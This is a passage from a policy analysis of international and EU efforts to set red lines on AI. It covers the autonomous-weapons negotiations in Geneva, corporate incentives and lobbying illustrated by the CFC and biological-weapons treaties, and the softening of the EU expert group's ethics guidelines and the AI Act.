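The debate on autonomous weapons began in the UN's human-rights bodies. In 2013 Christof Heyns, an expert who reported to the Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, warned that such weapons might target civilians automatically. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation said on the podcast Global Dispatches that his warning led states to start discussing the weapons in Geneva in 2014. They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. The forum looked suitable because one of these protocols had banned blinding lasers before any army fielded them.

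Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a description in its software. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if its operator makes the decisions, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

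By the end of 2021, the ICRC (2021) thought most states were ready to give up some autonomous weapons and limit the use of others. But the review conference that December agreed only to "intensify" the talks.

In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: The autonomous targeting of humans by machines". But they did not ask for a ban on every autonomous weapon, according to Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026).

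### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of new rules favour a two-tier approach, in which states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. A drone that searches for soldiers to kill would be illegal under either proposal. A gun that shoots down missiles could stay in service, but rules might limit where and for how long it operates, or require human supervision.

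The approach, which combines prohibitions with positive standards, lets a government give up the weapons people find most repugnant and keep its missile defences. But delegates negotiate the prohibitions and standards at the same time, so campaigners for the best-known red line in military AI have not followed the prohibitions-first strategy.

A government could keep a ban on poison gas by deciding once not to make it, but it may have to comply with a ban on weapons that target people again on every mission. A software update could probably enable a drone that recognizes tanks to recognize soldiers too.

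### What counts as meaningful human control

A government could describe several different arrangements as human control. If a commander sends twenty drones to destroy armoured vehicles in a valley, a person might approve every strike, or the drones might attack unless someone watching them objects within ten seconds. Alternatively, the commander might choose the valley, a two-hour period and the type of target, after which nobody can intervene.

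Even if a human approves every strike, the approval may not be meaningful. An officer who confirms eighty machine-suggested strikes an hour formally decides on each one, but has 45 seconds to do so and probably little idea why the machine suggested it.

Governments have chosen their words with these differences in mind. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and a commander can exercise that judgement before the drones take off. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it described them as weapons that nobody can stop once started, that kill indiscriminately and learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing under the ban. After the 2023 vote, Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm must not be in "full control" of decisions to kill,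 which does not rule out partial control.

The meaning of human control is also unsettled for nuclear weapons. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds broad agreement that humans should keep control over nuclear decisions, but differing views of what that involves. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes three powers rapidly adding AI to their nuclear systems without having agreed on what human control means.

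### The review conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty arrived in Geneva in a fairly strong position. A group of government experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states had backed a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference start formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons.

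About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. All three had argued in earlier rounds that existing law was enough. The United States had also objected to international control of AI in general.

The convention works by consensus, so the opponents could block agreement without a majority. Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Talks on the final night ran past four in the morning, with hours of argument over a few words. Some delegations would not accept one of these, "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

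Under the resulting two-year mandate, a group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, so a binding protocol is still possible. The Swiss president of the conference said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate, so the two-tier approach has survived as a way of organizing the talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports, although Secretary-General Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that wants new law found it disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

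The 163 votes in New York and the roughly 100 supporters in Geneva are not directly comparable, because many UN members do not belong to the convention. Voting for a call to negotiate is also easier than pressing for binding rules against the wishes of the United States and Russia.

### Whether existing law is enough

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander who releases a weapon near a busy road breaks this law if the weapon cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier. On this view, a ban on indiscriminate autonomous weapons would repeat an existing rule, and a ban on accurate ones would outlaw weapons that might do less harm than artillery.

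Critics reply that these rules assume someone can judge each particular attack. To decide whether harm to civilians would be excessive, a commander needs to know roughly what the weapon will hit and who will be nearby. The Red Cross warns that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, and the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such complex assessments. It may also be hard to hold anyone responsible if an attack goes wrong.

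The office also fears that armed groups and criminals will get hold of weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. This is a weaker argument for a treaty among states, since such groups already ignore the law. But a ban could reduce production of these weapons, leaving fewer to steal or buy.

The case for relying on existing law is fairly strong for indiscriminate weapons but weak for the proposed ban on targeting people. Soldiers are lawful targets in war, so a machine that reliably killed only enemy soldiers could comply with humanitarian law. Someone who thinks no machine should choose a human to kill would still object to such a machine, and only a new rule could prohibit it.

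A treaty that required "meaningful human control" without defining it would let each government decide how much control a commander needs, as existing law already does.

### Why one process produced a sentence and the other a mandate

Two states are more likely to be unanimous than 128, but the number of parties is not the only difference. The opposition in Geneva came from countries that make weapons and expect to use them, and even a smaller meeting of the United States, Russia and Israel would hardly have produced a ban.

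What countries would give up under a ban explains more. No president gains much from letting a machine decide on nuclear war, because the president would lose control and an error could destroy the country. This also explains why Trump could support a limit while believing that the United States was at least a year ahead. By contrast, armies fighting in Ukraine and elsewhere have good reasons to want autonomous drones, which can keep attacking after an enemy has jammed their radio link.

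Procedure affected how governments handled their disagreement. In Shenzhen, two governments could each publish the account that suited them without reconciling the two. In Geneva, delegates had to agree on one text, so they spent the night finding wording that committed nobody to a treaty. A majority vote would have avoided the veto but might have changed little for the main powers, judging by the nuclear resolution, which passed easily despite opposition from the United States, Russia, France and Britain.

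Some observers and former military officers therefore want states to prepare for a process outside the convention, like those that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. A group of willing countries could write a stricter ban on autonomous weapons and agree not to use them against one another, but the treaty would probably begin without the states with the most to give up.

The language became less precise as the subject widened. The 2024 sentence concerns a single decision that everyone can identify. By Shenzhen, the subject was military operations in general, and the two governments no longer described it the same way. Delegates in Geneva have to define the weapon, the target and the degree of control, and they have much less shared interest.

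### Agreement on the ban or on the wording

Military rivals appear to agree that a machine should not make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. No government is known to want a machine that can start a nuclear war, and countries that voted against the UN resolution have declared the same limit for themselves. It is much less clear how far they agree about the systems that advise the person deciding. SIPRI (2025) recommends going beyond the idea of a "human in the loop" by specifying the level and degree of human control and setting clear red lines.

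So far, the Shenzhen understanding is a shared phrase that does not require either country to give up any identifiable weapon. A drone that hunts for targets by itself would be allowed under Bessent's account if a human launched the operation, but it could be forbidden under the Chinese defence ministry's March statement.

Governments in Geneva may all reject weapons that nobody can control or stop, but this rules out little that armies want. Many governments want to prohibit weapons that target people, while several of the most heavily armed do not, and changing "negotiate" to "develop" did not resolve that dispute. The experts could make progress before 2028 by asking each government which arrangements it would forbid in cases such as the drones in the valley. Some governments may prefer not to answer, because a definition would show who has to give something up.

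## When companies gain from a common prohibition and when they gain from dispute

Companies, like governments, may prefer a vague rule if a precise one would hurt their interests. Yet some have asked for limits on their own products. Premise 5 is that commercial interests will not prevent an agreement on prohibitions. That depends largely on whether a ban would also bind a company's rivals, and on how much the company can earn while people argue about the ban.

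### Why a company may want a ban but refuse to stop alone

Two AI companies are deciding whether to release a type of system that governments are considering banning. The figures here are illustrative. If both companies respect the proposed line, each earns 8. If both cross it, they share the customers and pay for the resulting accidents and lawsuits, so each earns 6. If only one crosses it, that company takes most of the market and earns 12, while the other earns 3.

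| Company A | Company B | Earnings of A and B without a penalty | Earnings with a penalty of 5 for crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respects | Respects | 8 and 8 | 8 and 8 |
| Crosses | Respects | 12 and 3 | 7 and 3 |
| Respects | Crosses | 3 and 12 | 3 and 7 |
| Crosses | Crosses | 6 and 6 | 1 and 1 |

Without a penalty, each company earns more by crossing the red line, whatever its rival does. It earns 12 instead of 8 if the rival holds back, and 6 instead of 3 if the rival crosses. Both therefore cross and earn 6, although each would earn 8 if both held back. With a penalty of 5, crossing earns only 7 if the rival holds back and 1 if the rival crosses, so holding back becomes the better choice in both cases. Both companies then earn 8, and neither pays the penalty. An executive who calls for a binding ban while still selling the product therefore isn't necessarily a hypocrite.

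Regulators also have to catch the offenders. If they detect only half of all breaches, a penalty of 5 averages only 2.5 per breach, and crossing the line becomes profitable again unless they raise the penalty above 8. This is a problem for existing AI rules, because more than half of the national prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected have no provision for detecting breaches.

If only A's government imposes the penalty, B will cross the red line, and A will earn 3 by holding back or 1 by crossing too. A therefore prefers a common ban (8) to no ban (6), and no ban to a national one (3). Its lobbyists can sincerely support an international ban while fighting the same ban at home. They can also support the international ban insincerely, if they expect the talks to fail.

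The example assumes equally strong companies. A market leader that would earn 9 even if both crossed would rather have no ban. The figures also leave out the effects on everyone else. The public may suffer far more than the companies when both cross, and companies may want a common restriction only because it lets them raise prices.

### What a year of delay is worth

Suppose a ban would cost a company $200 million a year. If spending $5 million on lobbying and research raises the chance of a one-year delay by five percentage points, the company avoids an average of $10 million in losses (0.05 × $200 million). The campaign breaks even at 2.5 points, so it can be a good investment even though it probably won't delay the ban. The company only has to create enough doubt for officials to order another review, without convincing anyone that its product is safe.

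A dispute over definitions can delay enforcement, just as a dispute over evidence can. Officials cannot easily enforce a ban on AI systems that "substantially" help people design weapons until somebody decides how much help is substantial. While officials consult on the definition, a company can keep selling its product.

Delay also makes penalties cheaper. Shapira and Zingales (2023) studied DuPont's emissions of PFOA, a toxic chemical, using internal company documents that came out in trials. They concluded that polluting was the best choice for shareholders at the time, even allowing for the expected legal liability, because that liability lay so far in the future. To illustrate, for a company that discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year, damages of $300 million due in twenty years are equivalent to about $45 million today. Shapira and Zingales (2026) discuss remedies that include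 shortening the delay and punishing companies that destroy evidence.

### Telling manufactured doubt from honest disagreement

*The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as deliberately misrepresenting knowable facts to promote an agenda. Its examples include asbestos companies and the American football league's response to evidence of brain disease in players. The best-documented case is tobacco. According to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, the first solid evidence that smoking is dangerous appeared in 1950, and the industry began working to discredit it almost immediately. The details became public much later, when a few thousand secret company documents leaked in 1994 and a legal settlement released millions more in 1998. The documents showed that the industry had paid researchers and even created its own journals to cast doubt on the dangers (Smith and McDaniel, 2016,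 *The Policy Dystopia Model*).

Regulators rarely have such documents when they need them, so they have to judge a company by how it argues. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* examines what two tobacco companies told the British government when it was considering standardized cigarette packets. The companies held published studies to an unrealistic standard of perfection and dismissed whole research methods. They also left out the industry's own highly relevant research on packaging.

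An honest critic should apply the same standard to all the evidence, disclose unfavourable findings and be able to say what evidence or definition would be good enough. An objection can be right even if the person making it has a financial interest. Some of the AI researchers who doubted that anyone could measure "autonomous self-improvement" worked for leading AI companies. But most of those interviewed also ranked automated AI research among the most severe risks, so they were probably not inventing difficulties to protect a product.

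### Who gains from a ban

A company can profit from a ban if it sells a substitute for the forbidden product, or if the ban would hurt its competitors more. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of such cases in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* retells the story behind Yandle's title. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil. Bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed the legal shops that competed with their moonshine. The bootleggers' only reason was money, so they might not have won the ban without the moral reason the Baptists supplied.

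The Baptists and bootleggers agree on an outcome for different reasons, as in Sunstein's theory, and their agreement can break down in the same way. The bootleggers profit only if people keep drinking on Sundays, so they would presumably disagree with the Baptists as soon as someone proposed enforcing the law against moonshine.

Large companies may also welcome rules that small ones cannot afford to follow. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be 0.5 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but half for one with revenue of $100 million. Positive standards probably give large companies more of this advantage than prohibitions do, because running required tests takes more staff than leaving a product unreleased. A large AI company might therefore prefer a licensing system to a plain ban.

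### How DuPont came to support limits on CFCs

In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

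DuPont's caution looked fairly reasonable a few years later. By 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences had lowered its forecast of ozone loss from well over 10 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. But DuPont also stopped funding research on substitutes, so it would have had little to offer if the danger had proved real.

The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978 while European companies went on selling them, and by one estimate American producers lost 20 per cent of the world market as a result. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy* (Smith 1998) describes how DuPont then led the industry's opposition to further controls and urged that any new ones be international. DuPont's position matches company A's ranking in the race.

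British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont called for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions, arguing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It added that companies could introduce substitutes in about five years if they had a reason to, but that neither the market nor regulation had given them one. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that this announcement alone broke the industry's united front.

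DuPont wanted a limit on growth, however, while the American negotiators wanted to eliminate CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was a compromise that required cuts of 50 per cent and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Accounts of DuPont's reaction differ, though both may well be true. Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) quotes Edward Parson, a historian of the talks, as saying that the American producers "screamed bloody murder" over cuts that deep. Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont eventually supported the protocol because it expected American law to require a faster phase-out.

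On 24 March 1988 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Three weeks earlier its chairman had said that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000. The ozone treaty began as a graded limit and later became a ban, the reverse of the order that campaigners propose for AI.

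### Science, profit or a secret invention

DuPont said it had acted on the science. In the week before its announcement, an international panel had reported that ozone over some populated parts of the United States and Europe had fallen by as much as 3 per cent since 1969. The company had promised to stop in such circumstances, and three senators had just reminded it.

Maxwell and Briscoe emphasize profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity made by too many factories. Smith puts DuPont's annual CFC sales at about $600 million, or 2 per cent of the company's total, and its after-tax margin on them in the early 1980s at 3 per cent. If that margin still applied, another year of CFC sales was worth only about $18 million in profit. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face less competition, because they were harder to make. But customers would not pay those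 prices while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

In another version of the profit story, DuPont had secretly perfected a substitute and used the treaty to hurt its European rivals. Parson rejects this and traces it to a 1993 article that relied on executives at ICI, a British competitor. He says the important advances came after governments had agreed on the 50 per cent cuts. *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011) quotes the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replying that if companies could develop substitutes and begin replacing CFCs within three years, the problem was technologically trivial.

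Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether companies had been hiding inventions by counting patents that mentioned any of 14 CFC substitutes. She compared them with patents on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The treaty raised the number of patents by about 400 per cent in her main estimate and 135 per cent in a more cautious one. Companies hiding finished inventions would be expected to file a burst of patents as soon as the treaty created a market for them, but the number rose gradually. Dugoua also sees some merit in Pielke's point, since companies could make the early cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs and using them more efficiently. Cuts in refrigeration and air conditioning were harder because they needed new chemicals.

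The evidence therefore counts against the idea that DuPont had secretly invented a substitute, but it cannot show whether the company acted because of the science or for profit. The report that showed worse damage than expected also made stricter laws more likely, and DuPont's managers knew it. Smith found that the company's spending on substitutes stayed below half its usual rate for research until after the treaty. This suggests that DuPont supported a limit because it expected it could make substitutes, and invested heavily only once it was sure of customers.

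DuPont returned to its earlier arguments when regulators considered limiting the substitutes for CFCs. Some of these substitutes, called HCFCs, also damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did. When environmental groups proposed banning HCFCs, DuPont told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. Congress limited HCFCs anyway and taxed the windfall profits from CFCs. Electronics manufacturers, who had been among DuPont's most profitable customers, began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them.

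These were favourable conditions for premise 5. The product earned little, a few large companies could expect to sell its replacement, and buyers hardly noticed the higher price because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that conditions would be as favourable for climate policy. Among the proposed AI red lines, a ban on social scoring comes closest to these conditions, since most developers would lose few sales. A ban on AI systems that can improve themselves might stop a leading developer from building the product it most wants to build, and that product has no obvious substitute.

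### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

In July 1969 Britain submitted a draft treaty that dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and later that year the United States gave up its own biological weapons. In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical draft treaties, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. States that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons.

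The convention had no formal means of verification. The chairman of a congressional hearing in 2000, published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001), said this was because governments had not considered the weapons a significant military threat at the time. States were expected to watch each other and could take complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union then ran an enormous secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty.

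Companies lost almost nothing from this negative consensus, because none of them sold biological weapons. Their interests were at stake only when governments tried to add inspections. Talks on an inspection protocol began in 1995 and covered declarations of relevant laboratories and factories, investigations of suspected violations, and routine visits to declared sites that nobody had accused of a violation.

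*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), a joint article by the American drug industry and arms-control specialists, describes the industry's position. The industry accepted declarations and investigations, but thought routine visits would endanger its secrets and reputation for too little benefit. The specialists considered the visits essential. Both sides supported "managed access", under which a site's managers decide what inspectors may see and offer other ways to answer their questions.

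The industry had good reason to worry about inspections, because a single strain of bacteria can embody much of what a company has invested in a product, and an inspector could take it unnoticed. But a Pentagon official told the same hearing that military sites had gone through 270 inspections and similar activities under the chemical weapons treaty without any known loss of sensitive information. Those sites were not drug factories, so their record is only partly reassuring. The drug industry's trade association declined an invitation to testify.

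### Why the inspection protocol failed

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said no changes could save it. In his speech, the chief American negotiator gave the risk to confidential business information as one reason (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, Mahley 2001). He feared that inspectors could infer secrets from something as ordinary as the layout of a production line, and that competitors might make false accusations.

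Mahley objected mainly that inspections would not work. Dangerous chemicals come from a limited number of recognizable plants, but the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of sites that could do relevant biological work. Inspectors could visit only a few, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. He also objected that the protocol could expose American defences against biological attack, and that other countries wanted to use it to end export controls on sensitive technology.

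*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the US decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. Other governments thought the draft struck a reasonable balance between inspection and secrecy, according to NTI, an American organization that works on weapons threats. Some wanted to go ahead without the United States, but the chairman of the talks saw no sense in that, since the country had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

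The talks might have failed anyway. Ward (2004) points out in *The BWC Protocol* that they worked by consensus and that several participants made demands others could not accept. Russia wanted to define permitted quantities of dangerous agents, which could have given cover to an illegal programme. Russia and China both opposed investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Iran would not accept any protocol that left export controls unchanged. Western governments disagreed among themselves about how closely to copy the chemical weapons treaty. Ward had been deputy head of the American delegation, so he had some reason to spread the blame, but the demands he describes are in the negotiating papers.

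Commercial secrecy therefore looks like a contributing cause. It helped turn the United States against routine visits and gave American officials an argument that had support at home. But if the negotiators had dropped those visits, the United States would still have considered the draft useless for catching violators, and the disputes with Russia, China and Iran would have remained. The drug companies were more willing than some governments to accept investigations.

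AI developers could likewise accept a ban but object to how it is inspected. A developer might give up almost nothing by agreeing that no model should help people make biological weapons. But to check compliance, inspectors might need to examine the model and its training data, which competitors would want to have. The chemical industry faced a similar problem and still became a valuable partner in designing inspections for the chemical weapons treaty, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes. Governments could try to involve AI developers in the same way, but they would have to decide how much of a model a company may keep from inspectors.

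## What AI companies have done about red lines

AI companies had a say when European experts first tried to write red lines for AI. The drug industry got involved much later in the control of biological weapons, joining the argument over inspecting biological laboratories more than twenty years after governments had banned the weapons.

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked them to write voluntary ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations. Two members had the job of defining red lines for the guidelines: Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two held several workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens,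 automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

The final guidelines of April 2019 do not use the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group's many industry members had pushed to remove "red lines" from the whole document.

### How the wording changed

The AI HLEG, as the group called itself, published a draft on 18 December 2018 that put the four subjects under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". The group added a note that its members had not agreed on whether, or how far, these subjects raised concerns.

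| Proposed red line | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | A fundamental ethical concern, though the weapons might also reduce collateral damage | Does not apply to military systems |
| Scoring citizens | A danger to freedom if disproportionate; in limited areas, people should know how it works and ideally be able to opt out | Banned under certain conditions |
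| Identifying people by their faces | A strong concern unless existing law or core values clearly justify it | Live use by police banned, with exceptions |
| AI that hides what it is | Developers should make sure people know, or can check, that they are dealing with AI | A duty to disclose |

The experts kept one absolute prohibition in the draft, writing in a passage on citizens' rights that governments should never score citizens systematically. A few pages later, however, they discussed how to do such scoring transparently.

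Most of the softening took place before the public saw the text. In slides for a European Parliament panel the following March, Metzinger (2019) wrote that there were no longer any non-negotiable red lines, but that there could be situations in which no trade-off was ethically acceptable. The second idea reached the final guidelines. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) quotes the passages, under which some rights and principles, such as human dignity, are absolute, and work on a system "should not proceed in that form" where no acceptable trade-off exists.

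This is still a prohibition, but it is a formula of the kind Sunstein described and leaves each developer to decide when it applies. In practical terms, the guidelines gave developers a list of questions to ask themselves. Companies and others tested the list until December 2019, and the group published the final version in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*.

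### Whether industry was responsible

Like Metzinger, Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organization BEUC in the group, blamed industry. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had played down the risks of AI and made sure that "red lines" were removed from the text. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Her public statement, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), welcomed the guidelines as the work of a very diverse group and called for "concrete and pragmatic guidance", but did not mention red lines.

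The group's membership makes the accusation plausible. Metzinger's slides count 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, and only four of the 52 were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta put industry at 26, exactly half, by including the lobby associations. Pachl pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by an employee, by Digitaleurope, and by the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, which another member, Fanny Hidvegi, co-wrote, complains that this imbalance gave industry's concerns too much influence. (It also calls business representatives a majority, which is not quite right.)

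Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives a different account. The group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so in her view no set of members could impose its opinions on the rest. Any member, including Metzinger, could have refused to sign and published a dissent, but none did. On the most controversial points, members often did not divide by employer.

Her examples of those points are whether to mention artificial general intelligence and whether to include a principle of doing good, not red lines. Klöver and Fanta do support her on artificial general intelligence. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term dangers, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control. The two members who threatened to leave the group over it were academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The section ended up as a footnote.

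Consensus is also less neutral than Smuha suggests, because it stops a group of members from forcing words into a text but helps them keep words out. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed. Under a simple majority, the red lines would have needed 27 votes, and since 26 members came from industry, at least one of them would have had to vote in favour. Bergmann, who had helped draft the list, might have done so.

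The claim that industry members removed the term therefore rests on the accounts of two participants who wanted to keep it, and the person they accused has not denied it. This is reasonably good evidence about the term, but weaker evidence about the four prohibitions themselves, because the members disagreed about so much else that some of the prohibitions might have failed anyway. Part of the change also has an innocent explanation, as Smuha says the group added its section on trade-offs because commenters on the draft had asked what to do when two principles conflict.

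### Three months later, a ban

The guidelines were voluntary, so a red line in them would have bound no one. People most likely fought over the term anyway because voluntary language can end up in law. Access Now saw this as a strength of the guidelines, because the group that wrote them had based them on fundamental rights that courts already enforce.

Metzinger suspected that delay was the aim. He defined "ethics washing" as cultivating ethical debates to postpone, avoid or replace regulation. A year's delay can be worth a lot to a company even if it expects to be regulated eventually. The group had suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines in time. Smuha replied that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, that EU law already applied to AI, and that nobody had promised to hold off on new legislation.

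The group's next step fits her account better than his. In June 2019 the same experts published their policy recommendations, which included a ban on the mass-scale scoring of individuals with AI, according to ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* criticizes the recommendations for trying above all to spread AI as fast as possible, but acknowledges that they propose this ban and call for tighter limits on biometrics and for criteria for red lines. Smuha adds that the group wanted the Commission to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns" in the guidelines.

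Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl had been jointly responsible for drafting these recommendations. A group that was half industry, with a lobbyist among its lead drafters, had proposed a binding ban on scoring after declining to call it a red line in a voluntary text. The ban would barely affect most of the companies present, since few of them sold scoring systems. They had more to fear from a general category of non-negotiable limits, because someone could later add their own products to it.

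In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text on the subject in the world. He thought they could be the first draft of a global agreement, which would have to include China and the United States, or AI development would move to wherever it was unrestricted.

### What companies lobbied against in the AI Act

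The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with social scoring among the practices it would prohibit. More than a hundred campaign groups argued that the prohibitions and the high-risk rules did not go far enough.

In the best-documented corporate lobbying on the EU AI Act, American technology companies were mainly concerned with general-purpose AI rather than red lines. General-purpose AI means systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that other companies can adapt to many tasks. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) traces this lobbying through freedom-of-information requests and about a dozen interviews. The Commission had left general-purpose AI out of its proposal because it meant to regulate only high-risk uses. In 2022 France, which then chaired the talks among member states, proposed some requirements for developers of these systems.

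Google objected that this "completely shifts the burden" to the developer. In a paper for the Commission, it argued that general-purpose systems were not themselves high-risk and that some requirements would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice. It wanted the duties to fall on companies that adapt a model for a particular task. In a letter to the Czech government, which chaired the talks next, Microsoft said the Act needed no separate section on general-purpose AI.

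All of these objections are to positive standards. Those standards would have required developers of general-purpose models to run assessments and keep records, while the ban on social scoring only prohibited something they were not doing. This pattern gives premise 5 limited support. But Schyns works for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, and she concentrated on the largest American companies. She provides little evidence about firms that sell facial recognition to police forces, which had much more to lose from Article 5.

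Schyns also accuses the companies of reducing safety obligations and pushing aside concerns about human rights and discrimination. Members of the European Parliament wanted stronger protection for fundamental rights, but governments also weakened the protections through the Council, which introduced exceptions for law enforcement and security. Police forces and security services buy the systems that the strictest prohibitions cover.

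Companies may also have weakened the prohibitions without arguing against any of them. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), a summary of Schyns's report, the EU institutions narrowed the definition of an AI system during the negotiations. Article 5 applies only to AI systems, so the Act's ban on social scoring does not cover a program that scores welfare claimants by a fixed formula if the program falls outside that definition.

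Lobbying on general-purpose AI intensified in the last months of the negotiations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that technology companies had disproportionate and often top-level access to officials that year, and concludes that they largely got their way. The final Act still requires developers of the largest models to test them and report serious incidents, so the companies' success was partial.

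### Asking what a ban means

After the EU adopted the bans, companies turned to how the bans were defined. In late 2024 the Commission's AI Office consulted the public on the guidance it was preparing. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), which the Commission paid for, sorts the answers to the consultation's 88 questions. Of the roughly 380 respondents, 47 per cent were industry organizations or companies that supply or use AI systems, 14 per cent were civil-society groups, and just under 6 per cent were ordinary citizens.

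Respondents asked the Commission to clarify the prohibitions, which were already law, rather than drop them. They wanted "manipulation" and "significant harm" explained, with examples and clearer thresholds, particularly for marketing. They asked how to tell a forbidden emotion-recognition system from a permitted one in healthcare or safety, and what counted as "real-time" identification. Many feared that the definition of an AI system would cover ordinary software.

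Not all of this was obstruction. Digital-rights organizations also took part, and people who want a ban enforced have as much reason to ask for clear wording as people who want to escape it. A small company without lawyers also has good reason to ask whether its product is legal. CEPS found strong support for strict limits on live biometric identification.

The marketing industry's answer shows how hard it can be to tell the motives apart. In a draft response, FEDMA (2024), the Federation of European Data and Marketing, asked whether a "subliminal technique" includes tailoring content to a person's data. It pointed out that much marketing tries to influence behaviour, and argued that the Commission should therefore explicitly distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

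FEDMA asked a fair question and said what answer it would accept, which is one test of an honest objection. It suggested following the ICC Code, a code of conduct for advertisers that accepts persuasion if it is truthful, open and respects people's choices. But a company that knows which customers are lonely or in debt can send them truthful, clearly labelled advertisements when they are least able to resist. A regulator would still have to decide whether that respects their choices. If the Commission adopted the industry's code as its test, companies would have replaced part of the ban with their own standard without ever opposing the ban.

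### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

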